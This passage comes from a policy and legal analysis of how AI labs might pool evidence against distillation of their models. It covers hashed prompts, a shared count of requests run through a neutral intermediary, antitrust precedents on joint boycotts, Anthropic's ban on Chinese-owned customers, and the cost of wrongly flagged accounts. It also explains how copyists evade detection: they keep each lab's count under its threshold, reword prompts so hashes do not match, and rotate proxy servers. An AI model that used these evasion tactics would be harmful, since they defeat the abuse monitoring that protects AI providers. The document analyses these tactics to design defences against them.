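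For sharing, CNAS proposes account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and hashed prompts. It would exclude personal information about legitimate users and commercially sensitive information not directly related to the threat. These categories differ greatly in what they would tell a competitor:

| Evidence | Use to another lab | What a competitor could learn | Commercial sensitivity |
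|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed prompt | Finds the same prompt in its own records | Almost nothing, unless it already has the prompt | Low |
| Network address of a proxy server | Finds other accounts using that server | Little, although honest customers may use the same server | Low |
| Behavioral pattern, such as many new accounts sending similar prompts | Searches for the same pattern | Little from a general description, more from actual usage figures | Low to medium |
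| Email address, payment card or billing address | Links accounts opened under different names | Who the customer is, if the details are genuine | Medium |
| Customer's identity and usage volume | Confirms who is copying and on what scale | Whom its rival serves and how much they buy | High |
| Price, discount and contract terms | None | How to match or undercut its rival's offer | High |

An ordinary hash of a prompt reveals little to rival labs, but it can miss copying. The hash changes completely if the sender changes one letter, and copyists typically send thousands of variations. Labs could instead hash only the part of the prompt that stays the same, or use a similarity hash, which produces similar codes for similar texts. A similarity hash would catch more copyists but also reveal more, because a rival could test how closely its own guesses resemble the original prompt.

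This problem weakens CNAS's analogy with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that each can find and remove copies quickly. Someone who reposts a propaganda video often wants viewers to see the same video, but someone copying a model can have a program reword every prompt and still get useful training data.

Network addresses go out of date. According to CNAS, "transfer stations", which resell unauthorized access to American models, replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blacklist. The same servers often carry legitimate business traffic. An address shared by another lab is a useful reason to investigate an account but poor evidence for closing one.

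The customer's identity is the hardest case. A warning that certain accounts belong to Moonshot is valuable because it names the customer. If Moonshot opened those accounts under false names, the lab has no genuine customer relationship to keep from its rivals. But if the accounts belong to a reseller with thousands of honest users, the warning reveals a real and possibly large customer. Labs could reduce the risk by routinely sharing hashes and patterns but naming a company only when the evidence against it is strong.

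### What the labs gain by pooling

Suppose a copyist sends 2,400 requests a day and divides them evenly among Labs A, B and C. Each lab investigates any group of linked accounts that sends 1,000 or more requests in a day. Each sees only 800, so none investigates. If the labs combined their counts, they would see all 2,400 and find the campaign on its first day.

If, for example, three labs each flagged a copyist at 1,000 requests, the copyist could send 999 to each, or 2,997 in total, without being noticed. If the labs pooled their counts, it could send only 999 in total and would collect a third as much data. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers so that no single provider detects them, and switch routes automatically when one blocks them.

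A neutral intermediary could join the counts without showing the labs one another's customers:

1. The three labs agree on a secret key and do not give it to the intermediary.
2. Each lab takes an identifier that links the suspicious accounts, such as a payment card or the fixed part of a prompt, and uses the key to turn it into a code. The same identifier produces the same code at every lab.
3. Each lab sends the intermediary its codes and the day's count for each. The intermediary can't turn the codes back into card numbers or prompts without the key.
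4. The intermediary adds the counts for matching codes. When it gets 800 + 800 + 800 = 2,400, it tells the three labs only that this code has passed the threshold.
5. Each lab looks up the code in its own records, examines the accounts and decides by itself what to do.

The key is necessary because there are few enough card numbers and network addresses that, with ordinary hashes, the intermediary could hash them all and see which codes matched.

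Lab A could still work out that the other labs received at least 200 requests between them, because its own count is 800 and the threshold is 1,000. It would learn that its customer also buys from a rival, but not the exact number of requests or what the customer paid. The arrangement would also fail if a lab obtained the intermediary's records, because the lab has the key and could test the codes for particular customers. The Forum's staff could run the system, but the Forum depends on the labs for money, so a court would find an independent operator more convincing.

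Pooling would also make some honest customers look suspicious. A software company that sends 600 requests a day to each lab to compare their models would reach a combined 1,800 and trigger an alert. If the labs raised the joint threshold to 2,000, they would spare that company and still catch the copyist's 2,400 requests, but a more careful copyist could then avoid an alert by sending 1,999. Labs can reduce this problem by looking for suspicious prompts as well as high volume.

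The method depends on finding a link between the accounts at different labs. A copyist who used different cards, servers and prompts at each lab would produce three unrelated codes, and the intermediary would have nothing to add up. According to CNAS, transfer stations can disguise a customer's identity and location but cannot hide the prompts, because the model needs them to answer. Prompts are therefore the most promising link, although variations make them harder to match.

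Pooling observations would probably help less against the largest campaigns. Anthropic counted millions of exchanges on its own systems, far above any sensible threshold, and other companies' observations mainly helped it confirm who was responsible. The gain should be greater against campaigns that are small or just beginning, and for smaller developers with few staff to detect copying. Toner favors sharing threat intelligence because it also helps companies counter other kinds of misuse. Sharing would therefore be worthwhile even if distillation turned out to matter less than the labs claim.

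### What the government has added

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Companies in other industries already use such centers to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The plan gave the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

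Progress on the center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not say when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CNAS still called the center a proposal in June. That month Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, which he thought would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. The center's delays support his advice, although it also favors his own organization.

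Even a working center might not be the right place to pool evidence of distillation. CNAS sees it as a broad hub where government and industry could exchange intelligence on AI security, and would leave the rapid, high-volume matching of accounts and prompts to a forum run by the companies. The government would contribute information that only its intelligence agencies have. The NSA, for example, could tell labs which companies are behind anonymous accounts. Few AI companies have staff cleared to receive such information in classified form, so CNAS recommends sharing an unclassified version wherever possible.

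The White House has since put effort into other groups. In July 2026 it announced one in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described a White House AI task force in which CISA had no visible part. On November 12 an AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). This work mainly concerns attacks on infrastructure and would do little to help a lab recognize accounts used to copy its models.

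The White House addressed copying in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which Michael Kratsios issued on April 23, 2026. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo's four commitments. The administration would tell American AI companies about foreign copying campaigns, including the tactics and actors involved. It would also help the private sector "better coordinate" against them, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

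Soon afterward, on April 24, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory that partly met the commitments on information and best practices. It described the copyists' methods and listed warning signs for labs, such as new accounts that immediately use the maximum their subscription allows.

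The promise to help companies coordinate has produced less. The September advisory did not settle what antitrust law lets companies exchange. The antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August, according to Just Security. The memo is an instruction to federal departments and agencies, so it gives a lab no defense if a customer or competitor sues.

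## The 1941 fashion guild ruling and joint refusals to deal

A customer that sued over a shared blocklist would probably begin with the Supreme Court's 1941 ruling against dressmakers who had organized a boycott to stop the copying of dresses, which neither patents nor copyright prevented. AI developers also lack a clear legal right against copyists. However, people who copy models usually lie about who they are and break a contract, and the lower court in the dressmakers' case thought that rivals could act together against such conduct.

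### The guild's boycott

In the 1930s a manufacturer could copy a rival's new dress as soon as it went on sale, and the copy usually cost less. Designers called this "style piracy" and founded the Fashion Originators' Guild of America in 1932 to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) describes the system they built.

The guild pressured shops rather than the copyists. Its members registered their designs and agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent its members white cards naming the shops that cooperated and red cards naming those that did not. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

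The guild also policed its rules and judged disputes itself. It sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies, and it ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined those who sold to red-carded shops. After one fine of $1,500, it announced that the next violation would cost $5,000.

The threats worked because most shops needed the guild's dresses. In 1936 its 176 manufacturers sold more than 60 percent of the women's garments that wholesaled for $10.75 or more in the United States. The boycott cut copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75 percent, according to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week* (2013).

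The Federal Trade Commission ordered the guild to end its boycott. The guild replied that the boycott was reasonable and necessary and had benefited manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers. It also argued that copying was a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, so the boycott suppressed only unlawful competition. The commission refused to hear much of the guild's evidence.

### Why the courts rejected the guild's defense

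Justice Hugo Black, writing for a unanimous Court, agreed that the commission did not need to hear it. The guild aimed to destroy a competing kind of business, so the Court would not ask whether the guild's methods were reasonable, just as it would not ask whether a cartel's fixed price was. It did not matter that the commission had found no price fixing, limits on production or loss of quality.

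Black also rejected the tort argument, writing that even if every state treated copying as a tort, the designers could not combine to restrain interstate trade in response. The guild had become a private government with its own rules, trials and penalties. A designer who had suffered a legal wrong could sue the copyist and have the case decided by a court rather than by the copyist's competitors.

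The Court was less hostile to the designers than this suggests. The law professors C. Scott Hemphill and Jeannie Suk describe an early draft in which Black saw "much force" in the claim that designers had something like a property right. He then took up a colleague's suggestion to rule that a boycott was improper even if it defended a legal right. The law professor Robert Merges argued in 1996 that the Court should have asked whether the guild protected designs more cheaply than a formal legal right would have. AI developers could make the same argument for a blocklist, but the 1941 opinion leaves little room for it.

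AI developers would find more help in the Second Circuit's decision in *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1940), which the Supreme Court reviewed. The guild had offered to prove that some copyists got designs through bribery and burglary. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the guild because most of the copied dresses were already on public sale, where anyone could lawfully imitate them. But Hand thought designers could jointly refuse to supply shops that knowingly bought from people who had stolen unpublished designs or obtained designs through another crime or a broken promise.

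Hand's court therefore narrowed the commission's order so that it would not apply when a retailer knowingly bought dresses whose designs someone had obtained through fraud, bribery, another crime or a breach of contract. Nobody challenged this change in the Supreme Court, so the exception survived, but Black did not endorse it. His reasoning also weighs against the exception, because if designers may not combine to punish a tort, it is hard to see why they may combine to punish a fraud.

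The two opinions may be consistent if the legality of a boycott depends on what the boycotters refuse to do. In 1929 the Supreme Court suggested that competitors may jointly refuse to take part in unlawful conduct. In 1942 W. Wallace Kirkpatrick, an official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, distinguished this from a joint refusal to deal with someone because of an unrelated wrong. Labs that close the false accounts a copyist uses to harvest answers are refusing to take part in the copying itself. If they also refuse to sell the same company an ordinary translation service, they are punishing it, as the guild punished shops by withholding all dresses, not only those that competed with copies.

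### How later cases changed the boycott rule

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in the 1950s. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), Klor's, a San Francisco appliance shop, alleged that Broadway-Hale, a department store chain with a branch next door, had got ten national manufacturers and their distributors to refuse to supply Klor's or to supply it only on bad terms. The defendants replied that the public had lost nothing because hundreds of other shops sold competing appliances, some of them a few blocks away. The Court rejected this defense. It held that a boycott could be illegal even if its only victim was one small merchant, because a monopoly can grow by removing small merchants one at a time.

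On that reasoning, a start-up that lost access to three labs' models because of a mistaken accusation would not have to prove that AI prices rose for everyone else.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defense. The society, which had 69,000 members, forbade engineers to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. It argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that no finding was needed. The rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and the Court called the claim that competition itself is too dangerous "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

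AI developers could therefore prove that copied models make it easier to design biological weapons and still fail to justify a boycott. A judge might accept all their evidence but conclude that Congress, rather than a group of competitors, must respond to the danger.

However, the Court left the engineers free to seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, and it called preventing such bids a legitimate objective. This suggests that the labs should defend a blocklist primarily as a measure against fraud and secondarily as a safety measure. A seller cannot enforce its terms or decide whom to serve if it doesn't know who its customers are, and a market may also be more competitive when buyers honor their contracts.

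The U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the boycott rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. Its members voted to expel Pacific without giving it a reason or a hearing, and Pacific lost its share of the cooperative's profits, which had been about $10,000 in its last year as a member. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se and sent the case back for review under the rule of reason.

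The Court said that the boycotts it had condemned without further inquiry generally involved companies trying to disadvantage their competitors. These boycotts often cut the victim off from something it needed to compete, and the boycotters frequently dominated the market. They usually had no plausible argument that their conduct made the market work better. A boycott can be illegal per se without having all these features. But if a purchasing cooperative has neither market power nor exclusive access to something essential, a court should examine the actual effects of expelling a member.

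The Court also held that a hearing does not make a per se illegal boycott lawful, and that an otherwise lawful expulsion is not illegal just because the group held no hearing. The labs should still let an accused company respond, because that would reduce mistakes, but an appeals panel would not protect the blocklist in court. The guild had an appeals tribunal, which the Court treated as evidence that the guild was acting like a government.

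Procedure can matter more when Congress has approved self-regulation. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which the 1985 opinion discusses, the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to an outside dealer. Congress had given the exchange power to regulate its members, and the Court accepted that this power displaced part of the antitrust laws. But the exchange lost its protection from antitrust liability because it had refused to explain the order to the dealer or hear a reply. If Congress gave AI developers similar power to police copying, courts might expect them to give accused customers notice and a hearing.

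### Applying the cases to a shared blocklist

A blocklist of suspected distillers would resemble the guild's red cards in some ways and differ from them in others.

| Feature | Fashion guild | Shared AI blocklist | Whose case it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 176 competing manufacturers | A few competing developers of closed-weight models | The blocked customer's |
| How the copyist got the original | Usually from dresses on public sale | Usually through false accounts, in breach of contract | The labs' |
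| Who judges the accused | The guild's tribunals | The labs themselves | The blocked customer's |
| What members withhold | All their dresses | Model access, the means of copying | The labs', if they withhold nothing else |
| Who else loses supply | Shops that stocked copies | Resellers and their honest customers | The blocked customer's |
| Interest beyond sales | Jobs and fair dealing in the trade | National security | Neither side's, unless it bears on competition |

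Suppose Lab A catches a Chinese lab using false accounts and puts it on a list that Labs B and C have promised to honor. The promise is the agreement that Section 1 requires. If the labs called the list advisory but always followed it, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed in practice. Evidence that Lab B sometimes investigated a listed customer and kept serving it would help the defense.

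The court would then have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. The Chinese lab would argue that access to the American models is essential for it to compete, and it could cite the American agencies' claim that its development depends on distillation. The American labs strengthen this argument when they insist that copying explains their competitors' success. They would do better to rely on Toner's view that other factors mattered at least as much.

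The developers would also have to show that they lack market power. Buyers can turn to open-weight models, but the best are some months behind the leading closed-weight models. That gap may not matter to a customer doing routine translation. But a company that needs the best available programming model may have only two or three suppliers, and the blocklist would cut it off from all of them.

The labs would have a good chance of avoiding the per se rule if they listed only companies caught using false identities. They could plausibly argue that the list protects honest trade, and a blocklist of distillers would be new to the courts. Felstead, writing about agreements to pause AI development, notes that judges may decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. The rule would be more likely to apply if the labs also listed American start-ups that had merely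 trained on a rival's answers.

A joint refusal to supply resellers resembles the dress case even more closely. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court described the guild as competitors who threatened to withhold business from third parties unless those parties helped injure the competitors' rivals. Labs that cut off every reseller serving a suspected Chinese lab would be doing much the same. Hand's exception covered only retailers who knew about the fraud or breach, so it would not justify blocking a reseller that a customer had deceived.

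The labs could still lose under the rule of reason. Even if a blocklist has real benefits, the plaintiff can try to show that the labs could get them with less restraint on trade. An obvious alternative is for the labs to share their evidence and let each decide for itself whether to serve the customer. A binding promise to refuse changes the outcome only if a lab would otherwise keep the customer, and in that case it prevents the competition that Section 1 protects.

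A foreign state's involvement makes the labs' cause more sympathetic but does not give them a legal defense. A court seems unlikely to weigh national security after the Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety in the engineers' case. Official encouragement, such as the agencies' September advisory, would not provide a defense either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal.

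### When the buyer is abroad

Many of the companies the labs would most like to block are in China, where the Sherman Act has limited reach. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, 15 U.S.C. 6a, excludes foreign trade other than imports from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports, or on the business of a U.S. exporter. That effect must also give rise to the plaintiff's claim.

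The Supreme Court applied the second condition in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and companies that had bought vitamins abroad sued in an American court. The conspiracy also harmed American buyers, but the Court assumed that the foreign buyers' losses were independent of that harm. On that assumption, it held that the foreign buyers could not sue under the Sherman Act.

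The result for a shared blocklist depends on where the blocked company does business:

- **A company in Shanghai buys model access for use in China.** The labs are refusing to export a service. If only the company and its Chinese customers lose, the refusal falls outside the Sherman Act.
- **A reseller in Seattle buys access and sells it in Asia.** The refusal damages an American export business, so the reseller can sue, but only for the injury to its export business in the United States.
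- **A Chinese-owned company in California buys access for its office there.** This is trade within the United States. The 1982 law does not protect the labs, whoever owns the customer.
- **A Chinese lab sells its own models to Americans.** It can argue that the blocklist weakened those models and so reduced imports or competition in the United States.

The Chinese lab would struggle to win this argument, because it would have to show that the refusal deprived it of training data, that its model suffered as a result, and that this left American customers with a worse or more expensive choice. Some courts require the American effect to be an immediate consequence of the conduct, and a causal chain this long might fail that test. Others require only a reasonably close causal connection. The American labs could hardly deny that the effect was foreseeable, because they have said publicly that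 stopping distillation would help preserve the American lead.

The plaintiff would have more trouble with the second condition, because its immediate injury, the loss of model access in China, comes before any effect on American customers and does not result from it. The plaintiff would have a stronger claim over sales it then lost in the United States. American customers could bring their own claim if they paid more or lost a useful product.

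In the running example, the Singapore reseller would have a weak claim if all its translators and software firms were in Southeast Asia. If a third of them were in Texas, it could sue over the lost American business but would probably have to leave its other lost business out of the suit.

### Whether a foreign company can sue

A foreign company that meets these conditions has the same right to treble damages as an American one. The antitrust laws define a "person" who may sue to include corporations formed under foreign law, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Pfizer Inc. v. Government of India* (1978). In that case, India, Iran and the Philippines had sued six drug manufacturers, alleging among other things that the companies had fixed antibiotic prices. The Court held that foreign governments could sue too.

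It reasoned that suits by foreigners also protect Americans, because if foreign victims had no remedy, companies could join a worldwide conspiracy and use the profits from abroad to cover the damages they owed at home. The 1982 law has since weakened that protection by excluding many purely foreign losses.

Foreign governments may sue in U.S. courts only if the United States recognizes them and is at peace with them. A court dismissed Vietnam's claim in the same litigation because the United States no longer recognized its government. In 1982 Congress also limited most foreign governments to recovering their actual losses. These restrictions would matter if a Chinese ministry sued, but a private company such as Moonshot could still seek treble damages.

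A company that had used false accounts would have other reasons not to sue. Its own misconduct would not automatically defeat the claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Kiefer-Stewart v. Seagram* (1951) that a plaintiff's illegal conduct does not excuse an unlawful combination against it. But the labs could counterclaim for fraud and breach of contract, and demand the company's internal records, including evidence of how it trained its models. The company would also have to put a value on its loss, and a court is unlikely to compensate it for answers it had no right to collect.

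An honest reseller or a wrongly accused start-up would not have these problems. Its accounts would be genuine, it could easily document its lost sales, and a jury could readily understand how three large competitors had cut off its supply.

### How much liability an exemption would remove

An antitrust exemption would remove little liability for sharing technical evidence, because the boycott cases hardly apply when each lab remains free to choose its customers. It would mainly save the labs legal fees and time.

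Antitrust protection would remove somewhat more legal risk from a joint refusal to serve a lab in China that had used false accounts. Hand's exception, the 1985 ruling and the 1982 trade law would each give the American developers a respectable defense, and the plaintiff would struggle to prove a loss it could recover. But no Supreme Court decision clearly approves such a refusal, so a cautious lawyer would still advise each lab to act alone, as Anthropic already does in refusing Chinese-owned customers.

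A broad exemption would reduce the labs' antitrust risk by far the most when they jointly refuse to serve resellers, foreign-owned companies operating in the United States, and domestic start-ups. The labs' existing legal defenses are weakest against these customers. These customers are also more likely to be innocent and to have provable losses, so a mistaken accusation does the most harm in these cases.

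Congress could instead write Hand's exception into a statute that protects joint refusals to deal only when the target knowingly used fraud to copy a model. That would settle the conflict between Hand's opinion and Black's without letting the labs decide which customers threaten national security. How far the Collaboration Act would go depends on its boycott clause.

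## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and whom a shared ban would exclude

Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, and it needed no antitrust exemption because it acted alone. If OpenAI and Google agreed with Anthropic to apply the same rule, those companies would lose all three suppliers. Some of them would be copying the labs' models, but many would be ordinary businesses, and a few would be the labs' competitors.

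### What the rule says

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in unsupported regions, including China, but Chinese companies kept buying through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization whose owners control it from an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates. This includes any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. For example, a Chinese company's Paris subsidiary became ineligible even if all its staff and customers were French.

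Anthropic gave both security and commercial reasons for the ban. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and their foreign subsidiaries may be unable to refuse. These companies could use Claude to build military tools, or distill it and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. A single company may refuse customers for the commercial reason, but if three competitors gave it as grounds for a joint rule, a plaintiff would quote it as proof that they meant to weaken a rival.

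The rule also cost Anthropic revenue, which an executive put in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Anthropic's regional policy bars companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees, even those who work in a supported country. It also bars companies in which people or organizations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was introducing a new ban on employees of Russian companies, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of the policy and found them identical. Anthropic decides which countries it supports, so it can widen the ban by removing a country from its list.

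The ban has been hard to enforce. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans, calculates that this was roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how much Chinese-owned companies paid.

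An ownership rule works best against companies that tell the truth about their owners. Alibaba's largest reported campaign against Claude ran from May to July 2026, at least eight months after Anthropic's rule took effect. By then, the rule had probably turned away Chinese-owned companies that bought under their own names.

### What OpenAI and Google do instead

OpenAI does not offer its products in China, but its main new restriction applies to intermediaries. From November 20, 2026, services that give others direct access to its models need OpenAI's approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule covers routing services but not apps that only use a model for their own features. Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

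OpenAI's resellers must also refuse any user whom another reseller has banned, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese article on the rule's effect on resellers. OpenAI has thus created a shared blocklist among its resellers. Antitrust law generally treats a supplier's terms for its resellers more leniently than an agreement among rival suppliers. The rule also has a commercial side, because some resellers use pooled accounts to sell access at 5 to 30 percent of OpenAI's price. Huxiu expects the approval process to favor large, established services such as OpenRouter.

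Google restricts developers' access to its Gemini models by location rather than ownership, and its list of permitted countries omits mainland China.

Each company adopted its rules alone. Anthropic's latest policy update and OpenAI's approval rule took effect eight days apart, but they restrict different things.

Suppose a Chinese fund owns 55 percent of a Singapore reseller that buys from Labs A, B and C. If only Lab A adopts Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, the reseller can still buy from B and C, which gain the revenue A gives up. Losing revenue to competitors discourages A from making its ban broader than it thinks security requires. If all three labs adopt the ban together, none of them loses business to the others by excluding too many customers, and the reseller has to use weaker models.

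The argument for a common rule is that a company refused by one lab can copy another lab's model instead. Zhipu did something similar when it switched from Claude Fable to models with weaker safeguards. But a common ownership rule would do little to stop companies that copy models through false accounts, because those accounts also conceal who owns the company, and sharing evidence about the accounts would help more.

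### Customers and competitors who could be caught

A shared ban could exclude customers because of who owns them or because their use resembles copying.

| Group | What could exclude it | Does Anthropic's ownership rule already bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company | Its parent | Yes |
| Reseller | Its owners, or one customer's traffic | Only if its owners are in an unsupported region |
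| University | A Chinese parent institution, or bulk research queries | Sometimes |
| Start-up with minority Chinese investors | Their combined stakes or control rights | Sometimes |
| AI safety researcher | Thousands of similar or hostile prompts | No, unless the employer is barred |
| American company using Chinese open-weight models | Bulk queries to compare or train models | No |

Whether a ban excludes a start-up can depend on how ownership is counted. If three Chinese funds each own 20 percent of a California start-up, each is a minority investor, but together they own 60 percent. Anthropic's 2025 text refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural, which suggests that Anthropic would add the stakes together. Ownership through a chain is harder to count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Texas start-up. Multiplying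 the stakes gives the Chinese company only 36 percent of the start-up, but it controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. A single lab can settle such cases as they arise, but rivals with a common rule would have to agree on a method. A start-up excluded by that method could not find a supplier among them that counted differently.

Universities could fall under both tests. A scholar on leave from a Chinese university may still be its employee while working in Boston. Other academics send many queries because they distill models for research, a practice Toner describes as largely accepted if they aren't building a commercial competitor. Safety researchers may look even more suspicious. To find out how often a model gives dangerous answers, they may send thousands of variations on one prompt, try to get past the model's restrictions, or ask it to reveal its reasoning, all of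 which copyists also do.

A shared ban would most clearly reduce competition if it excluded American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Such a company might send the same 50,000 programming problems to Claude and to Kimi to see whether Kimi, the cheaper model, is good enough. Using Kimi is lawful, and Anthropic may well lose a sale because of the comparison. The company might also distill a small model from Claude for its own use. Anthropic's (2024) contract terms for customers on Google's cloud forbade training competing AI models without Anthropic's approval. If the labs jointly banned everyone who broke such a term, they would be deciding together who may compete with them.

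### Disputed account closures

Public evidence of mistaken closures comes mostly from users, and there is too little of it to estimate an error rate. In October 2026, people who had verified their identity with Russian passports reported that Anthropic closed their accounts immediately afterward. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes one as a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's regional policy does not mention citizenship.

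The user in Georgia received a letter stating that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of a violation and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not identify the violation. Another user appealed without success. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. Anthropic may have found other violations or been unable to tell where these people lived, since a passport proves citizenship rather than residence.

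Some users with Chinese passports kept their access to Claude, but one passed a check on October 31 and lost the account after a second check on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures. The mixed results are evidence that Anthropic had no blanket ban on Chinese citizens, but they also make it hard for an honest customer to know what will pass a check.

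TMTPost describes a user in mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic closed the user's account because its system judged the user to be under 18. The user had expected a ban for being in China and was baffled by the reason given. Anthropic was entitled to close the account on other grounds, but another lab that received only the label "under 18" would have been misinformed about the user's age.

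OpenAI's customers have also complained about account closures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified reports from November 7, including some from $200-a-month subscribers who said they had lost access to their saved chats.

### Why an accurate detector still flags many innocent customers

Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts and copyists run 10,000 of them. Its detector catches 90 percent of the copyists' accounts and flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones.

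- The detector correctly flags 90 percent of 10,000 accounts, or 9,000.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,990,000 accounts, or 9,990.

More than half of the 18,990 flagged accounts are therefore innocent. The detector rarely misjudges an account, but innocent accounts outnumber copyists' accounts 999 to 1. If copyists ran only 1,000 accounts, the lab would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Human review can remove many of these errors, but it costs money.

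A wrongful flag costs the customer more when every lab acts on it. If each of the 9,990 innocent customers lost $2,000 in moving to another lab, their losses would total about $20 million. If the other labs refused them too and each customer lost $50,000, the same detection errors would cost them about $500 million.

Sharing can also increase the number of customers who lose every supplier. Suppose a million honest businesses each use Labs A, B and C, and each lab wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. The result depends on whether the labs make the same mistakes:

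| Rule | Honest businesses cut off by all three labs if their mistakes are unrelated | If they all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts only on its own flags | Almost none | 1,000 |
| Every lab honors any lab's flag | 2,997 | 1,000 |
| All labs block after two labs flag the customer | About 3 | 1,000 |

Real labs would fall somewhere between the two columns, because their detectors rely on similar signs. A shared list that bans a customer on one lab's flag never protects honest businesses better than separate decisions do, and it can protect them much less. It also makes mistakes harder to discover. If Lab B keeps serving a customer that Lab A dropped and finds nothing wrong over the next six months, that is good evidence that Lab A made a mistake, but a shared ban would prevent Lab B from gathering it.

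### What happened when banks shared suspicions

Since 2001, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has let American financial institutions share information with each other about people and organizations they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Before sharing, each institution must register with the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and check that the other has registered. They must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to open or keep an account. If they meet these conditions, the law shields them from liability for disclosing the information and for not telling the customer.

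Section 314(b) protects the exchange of information and lets each bank decide what to do about the account. AI labs could likewise share information and make their own decisions about customers. The banking law is a poorer model for protecting customers, because someone who loses an account may never learn that another bank's warning was the reason.

Banks also drop whole classes of lawful customers, a practice known as de-risking. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed banks along the southwest border. It estimated that 80 percent of them limited or refused accounts for types of customers that drew extra regulatory scrutiny. The Treasury's 2023 *De-Risking Strategy* found that small money transmitters and charities working abroad were among those most affected, and identified profitability as the main cause. A charity that sends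 small sums to Somalia, for example, brings a bank little revenue but requires expensive checks.

None of this shows that Section 314(b) caused de-risking. Banks face heavy fines for serving the wrong customer, so they would have reason to avoid risky groups even if they never exchanged warnings. AI labs face no equivalent fine for serving a copyist, but they have a similar reason to avoid risky small accounts, since a $20 monthly subscription does not cover an hour of investigation. A lab under political pressure to stop Chinese copying could save money by refusing everyone with a Chinese passport or a Chinese investor. If the labs agreed on that policy, none of them would lose those customers to a rival that screened them individually.

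### How to protect excluded customers

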